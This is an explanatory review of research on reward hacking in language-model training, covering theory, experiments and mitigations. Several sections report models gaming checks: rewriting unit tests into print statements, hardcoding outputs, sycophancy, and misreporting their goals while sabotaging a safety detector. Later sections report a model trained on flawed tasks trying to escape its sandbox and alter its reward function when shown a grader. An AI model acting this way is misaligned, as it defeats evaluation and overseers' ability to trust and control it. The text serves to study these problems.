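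This experiment used a simulated audience and had no reward model or PPO, so it wasn't RLHF. In the simpler of two methods, the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience had preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. But both methods make the model more likely to produce text the audience preferred, for whatever reason, so they can show how pressure for approval affects honesty.

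The most striking result came from Qwen, one of the two models, on social media. After text feedback, its posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. But the share containing disinformation, according to GPT-4o, rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 for the 1,024 test articles, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

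Unlike Qwen's, Llama's disinformation rate fell on the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. Pressure for engagement evidently doesn't always increase disinformation. In the election task, the rate rose in both models, from 5.70% to 7.23% in Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% in Llama.

Some results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters defined only by details such as age, education and income instead of by biographies, and election disinformation didn't change on average. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased with both audiences, so those results are more reliable. In one populist example, the trained model described the "radical progressive left" as attacking the Constitution, where the original model had just called the candidate a defender of it.

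El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the figure for the simulated customers. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading ones. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabricated claim, which might reduce the effect.

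## Do the mathematical results show that reward hacking is unavoidable?

Several theorems prove that almost any imperfect proxy reward could favour a worse policy over a better one. This seems to support the papers that call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorems don't prove that training will find the worse policy, or that the harm will be large if it does. Both outcomes depend on the starting model, the kind of errors in the reward and how hard the developer optimises.

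### When can a proxy never mislead?

The best-known theorem is by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁(π) is the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) is its average proxy reward, the rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ with

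J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. This standard is strict because a single reversal among the possible policies violates it. A tie isn't a reversal, so a proxy can ignore some distinctions and still meet the standard.

In an invented example, a model can answer a prompt in only three ways, and the proxy resembles a toxicity detector that flags only open hate.

| Answer | True value | Proxy score |
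|---|---|---|
| Fair | 2 | 1 |
| Politely biased | 0 | 1 |
| Openly hateful | −2 | 0 |

Among the three policies that always give the same answer, the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. It gives the fair policy and the politely biased one the same reward, and the hateful one a lower reward. The two rewards are therefore unhackable on this set of policies.

But a language model samples its answers, so it can mix different kinds. A policy that answers fairly 90% of the time and hatefully 10% of the time has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. Switching to a policy that is always politely biased raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 0.

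Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this is possible with nearly every proxy. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose answers at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) A constant proxy is useless for training, and one that ranks every policy correctly has no flaw to exploit.

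This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for its answers. With three possible answers, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same answer. Policies with equal true value lie on a straight line across the triangle, and so do policies with equal proxy scores. If the two kinds of line run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing inside the triangle there are two policies where one has the higher true value and the other has the higher proxy score.

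To avoid this, the lines must be parallel. In the example, if fair answers score 1 and hateful ones 0, politely biased answers would have to score exactly 0.5. At 0.49, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy would give a higher score (0.495) to a policy that is fair 49.5% of the time and hateful 50.5% of the time than to one that is always politely biased. The true value of the mixture is lower, but only by 0.02, so a proxy can be hackable without doing serious harm.

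Looking only at policies with high proxy scores, or only at those that nearly always give the same answer, doesn't help. A policy that is fair 99% of the time and hateful 1% of the time meets both conditions, with a proxy score of 0.99 and a true value of 1.96. The proxy still ranks it below a policy that is always politely biased.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as a dozen saved checkpoints that a developer is choosing among. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, like the one for the three pure policies. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy without already knowing how good the checkpoints are.

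Real training falls between the two cases. A network with a few billion parameters can't represent every possible policy over long texts, so the theorem for all stochastic policies may not strictly apply to the policies training can reach. Some, but not all, infinite but restricted sets of policies allow useful unhackable proxies.

### Will training find the worse policy?

The theorem proves that a harmful change to the policy exists, but not that training will make it. Suppose the reference model in the example answers fairly 80% of the time, with polite bias 10% and with open hate 10%. Fair and politely biased answers have the same proxy score, so under the formula for the best policy their ratio stays at eight to one. As β approaches zero, hateful answers disappear and the policy approaches 88.9% fair and 11.1% politely biased answers. Optimising this hackable proxy therefore improves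 the model, raising its true value from 1.4 towards 1.78.

If polite bias scores 1.1 instead of 1, lowering β first raises the true value and then reduces it, much as in the earlier example with several values of β. So limited optimisation of a flawed proxy can still improve a model.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, up to 2022, developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. They also point out that their definition counts some reversals between the proxy and true rewards that hardly matter. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would get a low proxy score and a very high true one. That possible policy makes the proxy hackable, but training is very unlikely to find it. They recommend limiting the policies or the optimisation, and testing the resulting model before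 releasing it.

### When the KL penalty fails

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. They write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. What matters is how quickly extreme errors become rare. X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

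e^(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that chance is 1/x³, the error is heavy-tailed. If it is e^(−x), the error is light-tailed, as is a normally distributed error. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a learned reward might have "pathologically high values" in at least one direction.

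If the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can copy that model almost all the time and occasionally write something with an extremely high score. For example, it could add at least 10 points to its average by scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, or above 1,000,000 in one answer in 100,000. The table shows how far such policies are from the reference model under two assumptions about how often the reference model scores above x.

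| Score to exceed | Share of answers | KL divergence if the chance is 1/x³ | KL divergence if the chance is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy has to diverge from the reference model by about 10 nats in each case. With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero, so even a large β hardly penalises the policy.

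Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy can reach any average score while staying as close to the reference model as we like. If true value is light-tailed, it barely changes, since nearly all the answers are the same as before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because optimisation fails to raise true value, although the model does not become much worse. They also prove a more hopeful result: if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

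To see which case is more realistic, researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was very improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would have moved the policy by about 13 nats but raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. They couldn't search all possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, they found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these reward models.

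A score with a fixed range can't have this problem. Examples include a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and the product of helpfulness and safety that OpenAI used for GPT-5. But such a score can still reward the wrong answers, as the three-answer example shows.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found needs explaining. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because the errors depend on true quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no errors on answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on the other answers have a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased.

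Among answers that score above 4, ordinary ones with a large error in their favor outnumber truly excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. Raising the threshold increases that ratio. A reward model that judged most text well but was erratic about polite prejudice could fail in the same way, even if it underrated such text as often as it overrated it.

Even the heavy-tailed result shows only that high-scoring policies with low divergence exist, and training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of policies also score well, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

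### How large can the harm be?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low when the proxy leaves out some of the features people care about. The result relies on the assumptions that each extra unit of a feature adds less benefit than the last and requires giving up more of the other features. These assumptions are plausible for some problems, but much stronger than the assumption that the proxy is imperfect.

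*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), by contrast, bounds how much harm a reasonable proxy can do. The paper requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Under its definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

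Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a single prompt it is the sum of π(y)²/ρ(y) over all answers, minus 1, so it grows very quickly when a rare answer becomes common.

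The reference model's output is 80% fair, 10% politely biased and 10% hateful, with the original proxy scores of 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.885. The table applies the theorem to two policies that both have the highest possible proxy score.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.9% fair, 11.1% politely biased | 0.11 | at least +0.26 | +0.38 |
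| Always politely biased | 9 | no worse than −1.54 | −1.40 |

These policies receive the same proxy reward but differ in their distance from the reference model. The first stays very close to the reference model, and the theorem guarantees that it is better. The second always gives an answer that the reference model rarely gives, so the theorem allows for a large loss.

But estimating r requires judging true value independently of the proxy. If the people doing this couldn't recognise polite bias and rated those answers as highly as fair ones, they would find a perfect correlation of 1. The term containing χ² would then vanish, and the formula would appear to guarantee that constant polite bias was an improvement.

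Laidlaw and colleagues also tested limited optimisation in an RLHF experiment, where they treated a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, but optimising with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94.

The gains are small, and the "true" reward is itself a learned score, like the gold reward in Gao's experiments. The researchers didn't train a policy on it directly because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation. Still, the experiment shows that the same flawed proxy can help or harm, depending on how far the policy moves. In simulations of pandemic control and insulin dosing, however, the penalty that RLHF uses failed to improve on the base policy.

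Whether hacking is avoidable therefore depends partly on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking as Laidlaw defines it. The corrected proxy could still be hackable under Skalse's stricter definition.

### Too many situations to check

Another argument that reward hacking is inevitable is based on the number of situations a model may face. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would need to coordinate. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when task spaces are large and samples are finite.

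The framework has N agents, including people and AI systems, who exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates of each objective differ by no more than ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Neither more computing power nor perfect rationality can reduce it. But the result applies to some sets of objectives and beliefs, not necessarily typical ones. Nayebi also gives procedures that do reach agreement, so the theorem shows that agreement can be hard to reach, not that it is impossible.

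The claim about reward hacking depends on rare situations where mistakes are very harmful, which a finite sample tends to miss. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was trained on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. If some kind of request makes up one in 100,000 prompts, a random sample of that size has about a 72% chance of containing none. If there were a thousand such kinds of request, we would expect the sample to miss about 720 of them.

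This is a good argument that coverage gaps are unavoidable, but a gap leads to reward hacking only if the reward model favours the harmful output and training makes that output more common.

Nayebi concludes that human oversight should concentrate on the situations where safety matters most instead of covering everything evenly. OpenAI did something similar when it chose which texts people should label for its moderation classifier. Concentrating effort this way works only for dangers that somebody has thought of or that a classifier can partly detect.

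### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Much of the mathematics doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis for a simpler procedure, with no policy training or KL penalty, that keeps only outputs with a proxy score above some threshold. Under somewhat stricter assumptions about the tails, they got the same two results. As the threshold rises, the selected outputs end up no better on average than unselected ones if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, but true value keeps rising if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed.

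*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares a model and its developer to an employee and an employer. It cites the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. The paper argues that the same distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective.

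But distortion in this sense is less serious than hacking in Laidlaw's sense, which requires the result to be worse than the starting point. The teacher's pupils may lose some of what the test doesn't measure and still be better off overall than if the school had offered no incentive. So an argument that effort will shift doesn't establish that hacking will occur.

Reinforcement learning makes reward hacking more likely, because PPO can train a model to write text far from anything in the comparison data, while best-of-n sampling can only choose from what the model already writes. But best-of-n sampling and DPO can also over-optimise.

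Training a model to imitate good examples avoids the search for high scores, and Skalse and colleagues list it among the possible alternatives to optimising a reward. However, the model also imitates any prejudice in the examples. If developers choose the examples by their scores, as OpenAI did for some of text-davinci-002's training data, they reintroduce some of the selection for high scores.

### Which limits of RLHF can developers fix?

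Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could deal with a tractable problem by improving RLHF. Improving RLHF may also reduce a fundamental problem, but overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. The researchers call the distinction soft. For example, they classify labellers' careless mistakes as tractable, even though no developer could eliminate them all.

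They also count labellers' harmful opinions and the difficulty of recruiting a representative group as tractable. About half of the labellers in OpenAI's InstructGPT study were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. A developer can change who does the labelling and what instructions they receive. Another tractable problem is that people sometimes can't see enough to judge, and showing them more would help. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object instead of grasping it, because the labellers saw only a flat image and couldn't tell the difference.

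Two of the fundamental problems are that people can't evaluate difficult tasks well and that a model's output can mislead them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model that matched human judgments more accurately would only reproduce these mistakes.

Casper and colleagues say RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with rewards that developers write by hand, since people can recognise good behaviour that they would struggle to define. "Fundamental" here therefore doesn't mean that RLHF makes reward hacking worse than the alternatives. They recommend other safety measures to compensate for what RLHF can't fix.

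Better data can help with politely worded prejudice if labellers never see prejudiced programs, or if they approve of a stereotype they would reject after a clearer instruction. It is harder to fix confident, false claims about a group when labellers can't check them, or biases that show only across many answers.

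## Which changes to training reduce reward hacking, and what do they leave?

Developers can try to reduce reward hacking by improving the reward, limiting how hard training optimises it, or changing what the model learns before feedback training begins. Each approach has had some success in experiments, but these mostly measured flattery, cheating on coding tasks or openly toxic text, so their implications for politely worded prejudice are largely inferred.

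### Averaging several reward models

If one reward model overrates a bad answer by chance, another may not. An ensemble takes advantage of this by averaging the scores of several separately trained reward models. If each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, the average of n models has an error variance of

σ² · ( c + (1 − c)/n )

Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error variance to a fifth if the models' errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance only to 60%, and even a thousand models would leave half of it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons share any mistakes in them. If labellers approved of confident smears, every reward model in the ensemble would probably score smears highly.

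*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies, including an ensemble of the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues studied in 2023. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheating on code means hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests, as judged by GPT-4.

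| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

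The ensemble undid about half of the rise in sycophancy and less than a third of the rise in cheating. It also lost more than a third of the gain in helpfulness. The KL penalty shows a similar pattern, so part of the ensemble's benefit may come from weaker optimisation.

An ensemble would help even less where biased answers are also better in other ways. In the alignment tampering experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the bias grew even when the reward models came from other developers and had no preference for it.

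### Rewards from written rules

A rule-based reward, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4, asks a narrow question about each answer, such as whether it demeans a group. In its simplest form the total reward is

r(x, y) + w · v(x, y)

where v is 1 if the answer passes the rule and 0 if it fails, and w is the weight that the developer gives to the rule.

In an invented example, a reference model gives fair answers 80% of the time and smears 20% of the time, and the reward model scores smears 1 point higher. With β at 1, training raises the share of smears to 40%. The developer then adds a 2-point penalty for smears, but the classifier recognises only four in five of them. The share of smears falls to 17%, slightly below where it was before training, but smears that the classifier misses have grown from 4% of all answers to 11%. A much larger penalty would eliminate the recognised smears and leave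 the missed ones at 12%.

The rule therefore helps a great deal, up to the limit of what the classifier can recognise. It also needs somebody to write it.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, distinguishes tasks with automatic graders, such as unit tests, from tasks where a judge applies a looser rubric. According to the summary of his view in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a model can hack an automatic grader outright but can only flatter or game a judge. If he is right, written rules would make crude exploits rarer but leave subtler ones that are harder to notice.

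### Training a detector against a cheater

Beigi and colleagues' own method deliberately searches for exploits. They use PPO to train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. They also train a small network, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Auditor takes as input the internal numbers from which the reward model calculates its score, because a good answer and an exploit can get the same score from different numbers. The Hacker loses reward whenever the Auditor flags its answer, so each has to adapt to the other.

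Some of the Hacker's answers score highly because they are good. To pick out the exploits, the team compares each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and calculates

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by how far the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. C compares directions in the reward model's internal numbers, and is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred one does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. With a C of 0.9, the suspicion is then only 0.2, because the Hacker's answer seems to be a better version of what people liked. With a C of 0.1, the suspicion is 1.8.

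Ordinary RLHF then follows, with the reward

r(x, y) · A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls the severity. With γ at 1, an exploit that scores 3 but has an A of 0.2 earns 0.6. An honest answer that scores 2 with an A of 0.9 earns 1.8. (The formula only makes sense for positive scores. If a bad answer scores −2, an A of 0.1 improves its reward to −0.2.)

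This method gave the lowest rates of sycophancy and cheating of any reward training in the comparison, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Much of the benefit came from the Hacker's exploits. Retraining the reward model on those exploits, without the Auditor, gave about two thirds of the reduction in cheating.

The audited model still cheated on 18.4% of the coding tasks, compared with 3.8% before reward training. The team also knew which exploits to expect, and used independent measures to check that the Auditor's examples of good answers were good. To do the same for prejudice, they would need people who could recognise the prejudiced answers that labellers had preferred. The Auditor also can't separate smears from fair answers if the reward model represents them in the same way. Because the Auditor stays fixed while the final model trains against it, the model may drift towards whatever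 the Auditor misses, as with a toxicity detector.

### Stopping early and capping the score

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty in effect did no more than stop training early. The penalty also gives little protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Even with an independent measure of quality, one good result may not be enough.

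In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that cheating disappeared and then came back. They trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but mostly with checks that their own programs then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems. After that, they replaced the tests with simple print statements that any program would pass, and this soon became their main behavior. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs. A developer who checked only at step 20 would have thought the reward hacking had stopped.

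The cheating came back because honest solutions earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems, the larger model never returned to cheating, but the smaller one did. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, cheating returned sooner in both models. Choosing problems that a model can solve is therefore a partial remedy.

Wu and Tang also designed a penalty that reduces the reward for attempts that look like shortcuts. They used 60 pairs of ordinary sentences, which differed in whether they described taking a shortcut, to find a "shortcut" direction in the model's internal activations. An attempt loses some of its reward if it lies further in this direction than the average attempt at the same problem. When one attempt cheated and another didn't, the one that cheated lay further in this direction about 97% of the time. Wu and Tang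 report that the penalty suppressed cheating more reliably than steering the model's activations while it writes. They acknowledge that a real developer could more simply stop the model from editing the tests.

Anthropic has both stopped training early and repaired its training tasks. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), the company saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month to review them. More than 10% had problems, including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings.

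A developer can also limit the score itself. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by at most

e^(1/β)

This is 2.7 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A bounded score therefore helps little unless the KL penalty is fairly strong.

A cap can sometimes remove a mistaken preference altogether. In the earlier example with open hate at −4, polite bias at +1 and fair answers at 0, training with β at 1 raised polite bias from 20% to 47.4%. If the developer treats every score above 0 as 0, it rises only to 24.9%. But the cap also removes the extra reward for an excellent answer over an adequate one. The developer can't tell from the scores alone where to put the cap, and a cap at 1 would have changed nothing in this example.

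### Feedback during pretraining

All these methods start with a model that has already learned from whatever was in its pretraining data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to influence what the model learns at that stage. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In the most successful method, conditional training, an automatic toxicity classifier rated each sentence, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and the team started from the "good" marker when generating text.

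With conditional training, the model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining, and the score was still falling at the end of training. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on language tests. Filtering the data also worked well against toxicity, but it noticeably damaged the model's general ability in the two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. Conditional training avoids this damage because the model still learns from the bad text.

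Feedback worked better the earlier it began. Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models and switched them to training with feedback for the last half or the last tenth of the data. Neither version did as well as the model that had feedback throughout. In the test on personal information, the model with feedback throughout did as badly after ten rounds of adversarial prompts as a model given feedback late did after one. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but couldn't get competitive results, so they left it out, and the study doesn't compare these models with RLHF.

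Conditional training is also much less open to reward hacking, because it doesn't search for high scores. If a model learned perfectly, the "good" marker would change the odds of one kind of text relative to another by a factor of

g(a) / g(b)

where g is the share of each kind that the classifier labels good. Suppose that it labels 99% of smears and 95% of fair sentences good. The odds of a smear then rise by only 4%. If 0.99 and 0.95 were instead the two kinds' scores in reward training with β at 0.01, the best policy would raise the odds by a factor of about 55.

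Conditional training leaves the prejudice that the classifier labels good. If pretraining text on some subject is 20% open hate, 20% smears and 60% fair, and the classifier catches only the hate, a quarter of the "good" text consists of smears. Readers couldn't detect this from the published toxicity scores, because the team measured the output with the same classifier that had labelled the training data. The model also remained vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and its toxicity kept rising over ten rounds of them without levelling off.

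### Adding toxic text on purpose

Korbak and colleagues kept toxic text in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added more. They reasoned that a model that has seen very little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, so later training can't suppress toxicity without damaging something else.

A language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as

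largest |v · u| over all other features

where v is the feature's direction and u is the direction of another feature, both of length 1. The value is 0 if v is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The team found that a feature that was rare in the training data had more entanglement than the rest, and that adding examples of it reduced the difference.

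They then trained versions of Olmo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% from 4chan. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100. A higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

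| Pretraining data | Later treatment | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

Before treatment, the added text made the model considerably more toxic, as expected from Gehman and colleagues' experiments. But after DPO or steering, the model was much less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Steering became less effective again above 10% added text, and DPO mostly did too above 15%. Strong steering reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 2.6, but raised the loss to 3.23, which makes the model about 84% more uncertain about each token than without steering.

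Lee and colleagues had found that DPO leaves the machinery for toxic text in place, a result Li and colleagues cite as part of their inspiration. An automated search for harmful prompts did not confirm the worry that a model with a clearer representation of toxicity is also easier to turn back toward it. Without steering, the search succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% against the clean one. With strong steering, those rates fell to 38.5% and 46%. The steered 4chan model is still not safe against such attacks, since more than a third of them succeeded.

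The results also rely on Perspective scores, and nobody checked whether politely worded prejudice had decreased along with the abuse. A model trained on a forum full of slurs may learn a lot about slurs but little about bias in something like a reference letter.

### How learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that earned no reward. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a Hacker trained only to cheat on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, although flattery never raised its reward.

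MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a more alarming case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to produce reasoning about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and fake good behaviour. When someone asked about its goals, it answered that it wanted to help people, while its private reasoning gave hacking Anthropic's servers as its real goal. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

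RLHF fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, probably because the training prompts didn't adequately cover them. If the training prompts are all conversations, a model that behaves well in chat but sabotages code gets the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Training on chat can still improve other behaviour, but the objective doesn't require it. RLHF also made the problem harder to find, since a tester who only talked to the model would have seen nothing wrong.

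An independent replication suggests that how much reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour depends heavily on the model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with open models, training methods and tasks. The models consistently learned to cheat. Some then misbehaved badly on some tests, but the rate of such behaviour was neither high nor consistent across models.

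### Giving permission to cheat

Anthropic's most effective remedy for the spread of reward hacking into wider misbehaviour was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking is acceptable. The Decoder reports that this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it much worse.

This counterintuitive effect makes sense given what each version of the training rewards. When a model cheats despite a warning, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as cheating, whereas a model with permission to cheat is still following its instructions. Anthropic's explanation is similar: cheating learned with permission is less likely to generalize to deception and sabotage.

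An earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues had a similar result. They trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But when the training requests explained that the code was for a computer security class, the model could write it without also becoming malicious on other subjects, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Inoculation leaves the flawed reward in place, so a model that gets full reward for cheating still learns less about solving the problem and may keep cheating wherever it can. Anthropic also describes a separate study in which a model trained to imitate examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, did not learn to cheat in general. The examples in that study were fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps finding new exploits and earning rewards for them.

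### Cheating where there is a grade

A study by Qi and colleagues, published by Anthropic in August 2026, found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and called the result "Hacker Opus". ITmedia, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that there were 80 tasks, all of them real tasks in which cheating had occurred or was possible.

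In simulations, the trained model, Hacker Opus, tried to break out of its sandbox (its isolated environment), attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly. Yet on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus was no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the Internet when someone urged it to.

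However, when Anthropic added a prompt saying that the model's answer would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, it could get the model to do the things it had otherwise refused.

A visible grader may influence a model's behaviour because it was present whenever cheating was rewarded in training. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents whatever grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what that grader seems to reward. It compares this to an image classifier that did well on its training X-rays by learning to recognise which hospital had taken them instead of the signs of disease. A model that behaves well only when the apparent grader rewards it could likewise do well in training for the wrong reason.

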